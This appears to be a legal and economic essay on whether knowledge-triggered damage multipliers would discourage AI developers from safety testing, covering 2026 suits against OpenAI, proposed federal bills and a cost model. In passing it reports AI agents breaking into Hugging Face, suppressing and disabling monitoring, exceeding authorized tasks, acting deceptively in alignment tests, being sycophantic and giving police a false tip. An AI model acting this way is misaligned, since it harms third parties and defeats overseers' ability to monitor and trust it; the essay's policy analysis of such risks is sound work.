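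If nobody at OpenAI read the flags, they are better evidence that the company could have known about the danger than that it did know. They still strengthen the parents' case, and a developer that had never built a moderation system would have had no flags for plaintiffs to find. Trebling damages for knowing violations could therefore discourage monitoring after release as well as testing before it. But a developer that didn't monitor conversations would lack the flags it needs to interrupt dangerous ones.

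Dozens of private suits against OpenAI were pending by October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). One, similar to the earlier example of bad advice about medicines, was filed in May 2026 by the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student. They allege that ChatGPT's advice about drugs caused his death and that he could get past its safety warnings by expressing doubt about them. Their case that OpenAI acted knowingly would be much stronger if the company had measured that weakness before release.

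Courts may never reach the question of knowledge in some of these suits. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three that arose from a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment. A victim's widow replied that free speech does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

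Another federal judge in Florida was less favorable to developers in 2025, allowing product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, as long as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. If other courts accept OpenAI's argument instead, there will be no product liability damages to multiply, even if the company knew of the risk.

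### Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes ten counts. Five are under the state's consumer law, and the other five are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation. The state seeks damages, court orders, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

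Florida filed before it could use discovery, so most of its evidence was already public. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements. It bases the rest on "information and belief", much of it from press investigations, other plaintiffs' lawsuits and academic studies.

Florida alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o to about a week so that it could launch the model in May 2024, a day before a Google event, and that it overruled safety staff who asked for more time. The state quotes an employee saying that the company planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". If this is true, OpenAI knew less about the model's safety at launch than it had planned to. Under a strict knowledge trigger for treble damages, the shortened testing could have helped its defense.

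Florida's consumer law gives much less protection to a developer that avoids testing. Its $10,000 penalty is for willful violations, but the statute defines these to include conduct that the company should have known was unfair or deceptive. A developer that never tested could meet that definition about as easily as one whose model failed a test. But the definition is close to ordinary negligence, and the penalties go to the state instead of the people harmed.

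Florida says that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT and that OpenAI collects their data without their parents' consent. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 such children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

Florida also cites OpenAI's admission that a 2025 update had made GPT-4o "overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission appeared in an explanation that OpenAI published voluntarily and that helped outsiders understand what had gone wrong. A company that expects such admissions to be used in a lawsuit has a reason to disclose less.

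The claim against Altman is unusual because the state wants to hold him personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". Polinsky and Shavell object that punitive damages often fail to punish the culpable employees. That objection would not apply if an executive had to pay a judgment himself and the company did not reimburse him.

In September 2026, a judge returned Florida's suit against OpenAI from federal to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and to keep minors in the state off ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state cited the Hugging Face break-in, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the coding service RubyGems, and attempted hacks of US government websites.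 Florida's lawyers also pointed out that OpenAI's leaders had publicly supported outside restraints.

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. According to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that the dangers to teenagers, and to the public from rogue agents, were foreseeable, and that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately. The states are seeking penalties, and they want courts to bar OpenAI from building self-improving models until it can make sure that such systems will act in line with human values.

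These suits depend heavily on what OpenAI told the public. A developer could reduce its exposure to a deception claim by making its model safer or by advertising it more modestly. Modest advertising is cheaper, but it would help users who read the advertisements and not a bystander attacked by someone who used the model.

### California and the Hugging Face break-in

On November 16, 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over an attack on Hugging Face by about 700 of OpenAI's agents. The attack took place in July and lasted about two and a half days. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and wants the companies to change their practices, repay money they obtained improperly and give up the profits from the alleged violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state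 is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If each incident were one violation by both defendants, the maximum for 80 would be $400,000, too little to affect a company of OpenAI's size. Counting each of the 700 agents would raise the maximum to $3.5 million. If the court counted a violation for each Californian who had seen a misleading statement about safety, the maximum for a million people would be $5 billion.

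In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, which the trial judge had calculated largely by counting deceptive marketing materials for pelvic implants. When setting the amount, a California judge must consider the defendant's willfulness, the seriousness of the misconduct, and the defendant's wealth. A company can therefore owe more if it acted knowingly, though it can be penalized even if it didn't.

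The strongest allegation of knowledge is that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. California also relies on OpenAI's own reports, two of which Boone (2026) describes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

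Neither report can prove what OpenAI knew in July, but both could help California argue that the danger continues and that a court should order changes. Records of similar escapes before July would be far better evidence of OpenAI's knowledge. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Foreseeability would support a finding that OpenAI should have expected the attack, but it would not be enough under a statute that required actual knowledge.

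Disclosing incidents has mixed legal effects. If OpenAI had published all its incidents, the state would have had a weaker deception case but more public evidence that the break-in was foreseeable. By publishing some, the company gave its critics evidence and exposed itself to the charge that it was hiding the rest. Keeping no count would have been safer under a rule that required actual knowledge, but OpenAI would have been unable to learn from its mistakes.

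OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It says it has published detailed technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. Saying that other companies have the same problem could help OpenAI show that its practices were normal for the industry, but it also means conceding that the industry knew of the risk.

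Consumer and nuisance law may have appealed to the state because the main federal hacking statute requires intent. Weil warns in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. A damages multiplier would not fill that gap unless the legislature first made someone liable for the ordinary damages.

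### Verdicts against social media companies

No jury has yet considered OpenAI's internal records in the state cases, but juries have judged similar evidence about social media. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they were not. In August, a judge ordered a further $567 million in relief. New Mexico allows penalties of up to $5,000 per willful violation, so the jury's penalty represents at least 75,000 violations.

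The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a young woman for negligently designing addictive platforms. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million of it from Meta. Trebling the compensation would have added $6 million rather than $3 million. Either sum is negligible for Meta, but thousands of other people had brought similar suits. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle with nearly every state, and to add stronger protections for children.

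The large sums in the state cases came without treble damages. New Mexico did not have to prove how much each child had lost, which is a great advantage when a product harms many people slightly or in ways that are hard to measure. For the same reason, per-violation penalties may deter AI developers more than treble damages, which multiply losses that few victims can prove.

Internal research mattered in these cases. Jurors in Los Angeles heard about a Meta survey of teenagers and parents that found little connection between parental supervision and how well teenagers controlled their social media use. In related litigation, school districts cited a 2020 Meta project in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it stopped the project because the method was flawed, but one employee compared keeping quiet about the results to the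 behavior of tobacco companies.

Current and former Meta employees have also said that legal risk discouraged research. In September 2025 The Washington Post reported their claims that the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. The employees said this happened after Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, leaked internal studies in 2021. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022.

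If the employees are right, the Meta case is a closer parallel to the problem of untested AI models than the case of engineers who do not read patents, because only Meta could do much of the research. It still does not test the effect of a damages multiplier triggered by knowledge, because Meta had to fear that a leaked study could lead to congressional hearings, bad publicity and new regulation as well as damages.

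### Whether developers have changed

Developers have changed several practices since these legal threats appeared. The table shows why it is difficult to attribute the changes to liability.

| Change | Legal pressure | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic began buying and scanning books in 2024 | Employees' concern about copyright, before the authors sued | A need for large amounts of good text |
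| OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 | The Raine family had sued in August | Press coverage, a letter from 44 attorneys general and a federal inquiry |
| OpenAI tightened its security tests in summer 2026 | Possible claims over the Hugging Face break-in | Public alarm and damage to its own research systems |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 | Florida's suit and a California investigation | Business customers' need for reliable agents, and calls for government controls |

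The Raine suit probably influenced the parental controls, which came soon after it. But the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and 11 other companies in the same week that the family sued, and the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, demanded information from seven chatbot companies in September. OpenAI would therefore have had good reason to act even without the suit. Visible safety measures may also protect users less than they appear to. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, reported in October 2026 that some of the protections in OpenAI's later version of ChatGPT for teenagers did not work as intended.

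GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of a test result changing a release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026, but Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved it. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model follows its developer's intentions. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

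Supporters of a multiplier want developers to act as OpenAI did here. It tested its model, disliked the result and accepted a delay, even though no AI statute threatened it with treble damages. Liability may still have contributed to the decision. After the failed tests, OpenAI would have struggled to convince a jury that it did not know about the problem, and Florida was already suing it over an earlier, allegedly rushed launch.

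But businesses do not want to buy an agent that deceives them or ignores limits on its work, so developers have the strongest commercial reason to test for such hazards. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a hazard that customers seldom notice, such as a rare tendency to help someone plan an attack.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The shelved model is consistent with that. But a company being sued by ten states over safety would want judges and the public to believe this, so the delays are better evidence than the statement.

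Risk disclosures in securities filings are even weaker evidence. Companies list lawsuits and possible product failures partly so that investors can't later claim they weren't warned. A warning that liability could be expensive shows that the company's lawyers take the threat seriously, but its engineers may still run the same tests as before.

The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new rules, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build". But in October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay. By then, Anthropic had admitted that Claude models under test had given the police a false tip.

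After OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and reported the intrusions it found, although it could have chosen not to look. Its disclosures count against the most pessimistic predictions that developers will avoid looking for their own violations. Perhaps Anthropic thought that discovery would expose the intrusions anyway, or that its reputation for safety mattered more than the legal risk.

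Comparing hazards within one company would better isolate the effect of liability. If OpenAI expanded its tests for self-harm after the Raine suit but not its tests for equally serious hazards that nobody had sued over, the lawsuit would be a more likely cause than a general concern for safety. Researchers could also compare American developers with foreign ones largely beyond the reach of US courts. If both groups began testing more at the same time, customer demand or technical progress would be a better explanation than US damages.

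Either comparison would need records of the tests that developers considered and rejected, which companies rarely publish. Outsiders seldom hear about evaluations that a developer never built, though shelved models make the news. The public learned that OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in early 2025 only because the faulty update reached users and the company explained what had happened.

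## How proposed AI laws treat knowledge, and ways to write a multiplier

Most proposed AI liability laws would make it easier for victims to win compensation, but few would increase the amount. None of the proposals discussed here would treble a victim's damages because the developer knew of a hazard. If a legislature wrote such a rule, the details would determine whether it discouraged testing.

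### Proposals in which knowledge does not matter

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. These could be companies like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked. Stanciuc adds that a developer would be responsible for the harm even if it had taken reasonable care.

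In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks the question behind such proposals, whether negligence is an adequate basis for these claims if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm recommended strict liability for AI-related cyber incidents that cause death or serious physical injury, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

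The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would impose strict liability for disasters. It would classify developing and releasing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that courts have long applied to work such as blasting. Developers would be liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused more than $1 billion in property damage within a year, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Other frontier developers that contributed to the model would share the liability. The bill has no damages multiplier, but a state attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if the harm involved critical infrastructure.

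Under either proposal, a developer that never tested its model would owe the same damages as one that released it after a failed test, so neither proposal gives developers a reason to stay ignorant. But the damages aren't increased to account for victims who never collect.

The *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, does contain a multiplier. It would let people sue a company that used their data without their express prior consent. A successful plaintiff would receive the actual loss, three times the company's profits from the data, or $1,000, whichever is largest. The court could add punitive damages.

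The trebling in Hawley's bill depends on whether the plaintiff consented, so a company would owe the money even if it did not know that its training data included the plaintiff's. The bill also trebles the company's profits instead of the victim's loss. Few people could show how much profit a developer had made from their data, so most would probably claim the $1,000. For a million people, that would come to $1 billion. The bill sets no standard for punitive damages, and courts might limit them to reckless or malicious conduct, in which case the company's knowledge would matter. A patient who followed a chatbot's bad medical advice would have no claim under this bill.

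### Proposals based on what a developer should have known

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would let a victim sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. Liability for such a defect would be strict, meaning it would apply even if the developer had "exercised all possible care".

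Knowledge matters mainly in claims about warnings, where the victim would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or reasonably should have foreseen it, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer therefore could not defeat the claim just by proving that it had never run a test. The bill also defines "design" to include testing and auditing, so a victim could argue that skipping an important test was careless design.

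The AI LEAD Act's remedies include compensation, court orders and lawyers' fees, plus civil penalties if the U.S. Attorney General sues, but not a damages multiplier. The Act would let states keep or pass stronger protections. Massachusetts could probably keep multiplying damages for knowing violations under chapter 93A, and another state could add its own multiplier.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed a narrower law on hacking, the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would create both criminal and civil liability. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable measures against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. The operator, the person or company running the agent, would be liable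 if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports instead that operators would be liable for reckless deployment, which would be easier to prove than knowledge.

The "should have known" test will probably not protect many frontier developers. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes the lawyer Elimu Kajunju, who argues that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could claim not to have known they were capable of it. Lawsuits under the bill would then mostly concern whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable. If the operator test requires actual knowledge, operators could more easily claim ignorance. A business that bought an agent and never read its logs could say it did not know what the agent was likely to do. When a developer runs its own agents, as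 OpenAI did in the Hugging Face incident, a plaintiff could rely on the developer test instead.

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that even changing the hacking law might not help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Making a company pay for what it should have known is also different from sending someone to prison for it. Murphy says executives could face jail. Judges might interpret the standard more strictly in a criminal case, and if they did the same in civil cases, victims would find it harder to win.

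Two broader drafts would create a duty of care. The Trump America AI Act, a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A September 2026 draft, described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), would also give the federal government power to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. If a federal law also displaced general consumer statutes such as chapter 93A, injured users would lose the only existing multipliers likely to help them. Barnes & Thornburg think Blackburn's draft may leave substantial room for such statutes.

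### Shields for developers

Some proposals would limit developers' liability, including an Illinois bill that OpenAI has backed. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI. The protection would not apply if the developer had acted recklessly or willfully, according to NBC News.

Lummis's exception would reward ignorance much as a knowledge-triggered multiplier would, because finding a hazard could raise what a developer owes from nothing to the full loss. If courts never found an untested developer reckless, a developer concerned only with liability would lose money on every test. Lummis says her bill also requires transparency, and a duty to publish test results could offset this problem if developers also had to run the tests.

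| Proposal | Role of the developer's knowledge | Extra damages |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act (draft) | None | None reported |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act (model bill) | None | None, but civil penalties |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | None; liability depends on consent | Treble profits and punitive damages |
| AI LEAD Act | Warning claims require a risk that the developer knew of or should have foreseen | None |
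| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer must have known, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack | None reported, but criminal penalties |
| Lummis bill | Willful or reckless misconduct removes the shield | None reported |

### The White House's case for lawsuits, and objections to new liability

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. The argument has some economic support, because a developer usually knows more about its models than a regulator does, and the threat of damages lets it choose the cheapest precautions. Courts can also adapt to new technology. Ohm told the Senate that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, although he wanted Congress to adopt strict liability.

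Existing law may not make anyone liable, which weakens the White House's position. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. If Bessent wants developers to be liable for whatever they build, he would need a new law similar to the CLAIM Act.

In September 2026, AI executives signed a White House commitment to safety that President Trump called "morally binding". Under it, each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. A moral commitment gives an injured person no claim to damages, though a company that broke one might be sued for deceiving the public.

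Most Republicans at the Senate hearing worried more about competition with China. Senator Joni Ernst said that the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind. A multiplier could slow American developers without affecting foreign rivals beyond the reach of US courts. The AI LEAD Act would partly address this by requiring foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. That would make them easier to sue, but collecting damages could still be difficult.

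OpenAI is open to some legislation. After Altman declined to attend the hearing, a spokesperson said the company wanted to work with Hawley on a federal law that "materially raises the safety bar". Its support for the Illinois bill suggests that it prefers safety rules to greater liability.

Developers that release open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, have a better reason to object. They cannot repair or withdraw every copy once they learn of a hazard. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would still hold them responsible for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. A rule that multiplied damages for harm that occurred after the developer learned of a hazard would be even harder on them. For these models, it would be fairer to judge developers by what they knew at release.

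### Testing the designs in the economic model

A legislature could try to keep the penalty for releasing a known hazard without discouraging testing. One way to compare the options is to apply them to the partial-fix case from the earlier economic model, in which a developer can spend $120 million to halve a hazard.

The table below adds a weak test, which costs $1 million instead of $10 million and finds the hazard only one time in ten. A developer that runs the weak test and finds nothing avoids the multiplier, except under the automatic rules. Under the presumption in the table, courts treble damages in half the cases that untested developers lose. Figures are in millions of dollars, and bold marks the developer's cheapest choice.

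| Rule | Do not test | Weak test | Thorough test, then halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treble damages for knowing violations only | **80** | 83 | 114 |
| The same, but no multiplier after testing, mitigation and disclosure | 80 | 79 | **74** |
| The same as the first rule, plus a presumption of knowledge if the developer skipped a required test | 160 | **83** | 114 |
| Both changes together | 160 | 79 | **74** |
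| Automatic double damages | 160 | 155 | **114** |
| Automatic treble damages | 240 | 231 | **154** |

When the only remedy is the $500 million fix that removes the hazard completely, testing and fixing costs $110 million under every rule. Developers then test and fix only under the two automatic multipliers. Not testing is cheaper under the first two rules, and running the weak test is cheaper under the two rules with a presumption.

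### Discounts for disclosure

The False Claims Act lets courts award double damages instead of triple after prompt disclosure. A 2004 antitrust statute reduces damages further. A cartel member that receives leniency from the Justice Department and helps the victims' lawyers owes only single damages, and only for its own sales.

In the partial-fix case, a discount as small as the one in the False Claims Act would not be enough to make the developer test. If courts doubled damages instead of trebling them, and still applied the multiplier only half the time, testing and mitigating would cost $94 million, compared with $80 million for not testing. The developer would test only if the discount removed most or all of the multiplier.

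Even then, testing saves the developer only $6 million, and disclosure could easily cost it more than that. A published report of a hazard would help victims discover what had hurt them and prove it in court. If the report raised their chance of collecting ordinary damages from 40% to 50%, testing and mitigating would cost $84 million and the developer would again prefer not to test. The legislature could let developers report confidentially to a regulator, which would also avoid publishing instructions for misuse, but then users would not be warned.

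The discount can also encourage partial fixes. Suppose a developer that has found the hazard can choose between the $500 million full fix and the $120 million partial one. The full fix costs $380 million more and prevents another $500 million of harm, so it is worth making. With the multiplier, the developer chooses the full fix, because the partial one would cost $520 million including damages. If disclosure removes the multiplier, the partial fix costs $320 million including damages, and the developer chooses that instead. A court could deny the discount to a developer that had an affordable way to do more, but developers would then be less sure of receiving it.

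Developers might also list hundreds of possible hazards in a system card so that they could later claim to have disclosed whichever one caused an injury. To earn the discount, a developer should have to report the measured failure rate, what it did about the problem and how much of it remained.

Antitrust leniency works partly because each member of a cartel fears that another will report first. A developer that finds a hazard in its own model has no co-conspirators, but its employees could report it. The False Claims Act lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. A similar reward in an AI statute would make it riskier to hide a failed test. It would do less to stop developers from skipping tests, and managers might respond by letting fewer employees see the results.

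### Required tests and presumptions

A statute could instead require certain tests and presume that a developer knew of any hazard that a skipped test would probably have revealed. This would be more predictable than Karshtedt's proposal for patents, which would leave courts to decide case by case which omissions were reckless.

If the presumption led courts to treble damages half the time, not testing would cost the developer $160 million in the model, and a thorough test with the partial fix would cost $114 million. But if any test at all defeated the presumption, a weak test would cost only $83 million, and the developer would choose it. Expected harm to users would then be $190 million, only $10 million less than without testing. If the presumption still applied after an inadequate test, the weak test would cost about $155 million, and the developer would choose the thorough one.

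Someone therefore has to decide what counts as an adequate test. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a second model bill for states, offers a starting point. In deciding whether a model was defective, courts would consider whether its testers had enough independence, expertise, time and access to find foreseeable failures. They would also consider whether the developer had tested its control mechanisms under realistic conditions and retested the model after important changes. A token test is less likely to meet these criteria than a simple requirement to "evaluate" the model, but the criteria are vague enough that experts could argue over them at length.

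The presumption should cover only the hazards that the missing test was meant to find. If a developer skipped a cybersecurity test and its model gave bad advice about medicines, trebling the patient's damages would do little to encourage medical testing. Similarly, the AI LEAD Act treats a product that violates a safety law as defective only with respect to the risks that the law was meant to reduce.

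However, a rule about defects would not replace the multiplier. Suppose the rule raised an untested developer's chance of paying ordinary damages to 60%, and the only remedy was the $500 million fix. Not testing would cost $120 million, while testing and fixing would cost $110 million. But testing, finding the hazard and releasing the model unchanged would cost $90 million, so the developer would make the fix only if threatened with multiplied damages.

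Any list of required tests will also leave gaps. Developers would concentrate on the listed hazards, and new kinds of model would create hazards that aren't on the list. A regulator could update the list, but probably not as often as companies release models. The cost would be hardest on small developers, since they would pay for the same tests as larger rivals but earn much less from each model.

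A law could also fine developers for skipping the test, even if nobody was hurt. With a knowledge-triggered multiplier in place, the expected fine would have to exceed $34 million to make the developer test in the partial-fix case. If the government caught half of all violations, the actual fine would have to exceed $68 million. The usual limit in the Institute's strict liability bill, $5 million per violation, would be far too low.

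Outside auditors could reduce the need for such large penalties. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 discussion draft, would require large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and undergo third-party audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The audits would help most if they included the independent evaluations that Ramakrishnan recommends. Checking only whether a developer had followed its plan would be much less useful, because the developer could leave awkward tests out of the plan.

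### Duties to keep records

Required tests would not help plaintiffs much if a developer could delete the results. The Institute's product liability bill would require a frontier developer to keep its test results, incident reports and logs of model behavior for at least six years after release. If the developer could not produce the relevant records, the court could assume they were unfavorable to it, which is called an adverse inference.

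The Institute's bill is much stricter than the federal rule on lost electronic evidence. A policy of deleting evaluation logs after 30 days would violate the bill even if nobody had threatened to sue. The bill also appears to cover a developer that never ran the tests, since that developer would have no results to produce.

As written, though, the bill applies the inference only to whether the model was defective, and it does not multiply damages. A legislature that added a multiplier would have to extend the inference to what the developer knew. Otherwise a company could lose the ordinary claim because its records were missing and still avoid treble damages for the same reason.

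The duty to keep records could backfire if a knowledge-triggered multiplier came without a duty to test. Under the Institute's bill, courts would look for a written record of any decision to release a model despite identified risks. Such a record would be nearly perfect proof of a knowing violation, which would give developers another reason not to identify risks. Keeping logs for six years would also be expensive and could expose users' private conversations to hackers or lawyers. Developers could reduce that privacy risk by keeping full test records but removing personal details from the logs of ordinary use.

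### Automatic multipliers

In the model, automatic trebling, as in the Clayton Act, gives the strongest incentive to test. Not testing costs $240 million, compared with $154 million for testing and halving the hazard. A weak test is almost useless to the developer because the developer owes treble damages whatever the test finds. Discovery also weakens the incentive less. The developer would keep testing unless its records raised victims' chance of winning from 40% to about 69%, compared with 46% under single damages.

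Plaintiffs would not need to prove what anyone at the company knew, so trials would be shorter and old emails less important. The court would also not have to find a willful act, so the developer's insurance would be more likely to pay the victim, though it might not cover the multiplied part of the damages.

The main drawback is that careful developers would pay triple for harm they could not reasonably have prevented. With a 40% chance of paying, a developer facing treble damages expects to pay $1.20 for each dollar of harm, slightly more than the harm itself. But treble damages would attract more lawyers and lawsuits. If the chance of paying rose to 80%, the developer would expect to pay $2.40 for each dollar of harm. It would then give up a service that earned $200 million to avoid $100 million of expected harm, even if its customers valued the service highly.

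Automatic doubling would reduce this risk. In the model, not testing would cost $160 million, and testing and halving the hazard would cost $114 million, the same as under the presumption. But automatic doubling would not require a list of tests or lead to disputes about whether a test was adequate. A developer with a 40% chance of paying would expect to pay 80 cents for each dollar of harm, so it would still be slightly too careless. With an 80% chance, it would expect to pay $1.60, so overdeterrence would again be a problem, though a smaller one.

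A legislature could add a third multiple for developers that hid a hazard from users or regulators. Concealment makes liability easier to escape, so the economists' rule supports higher damages for it. The extra damages would apply only if the developer hid the result, so one that tested and reported what it found would owe no more than one that never tested. A developer that planned to hide any bad result would still have a reason not to test, but it would owe double damages for the harm either way.
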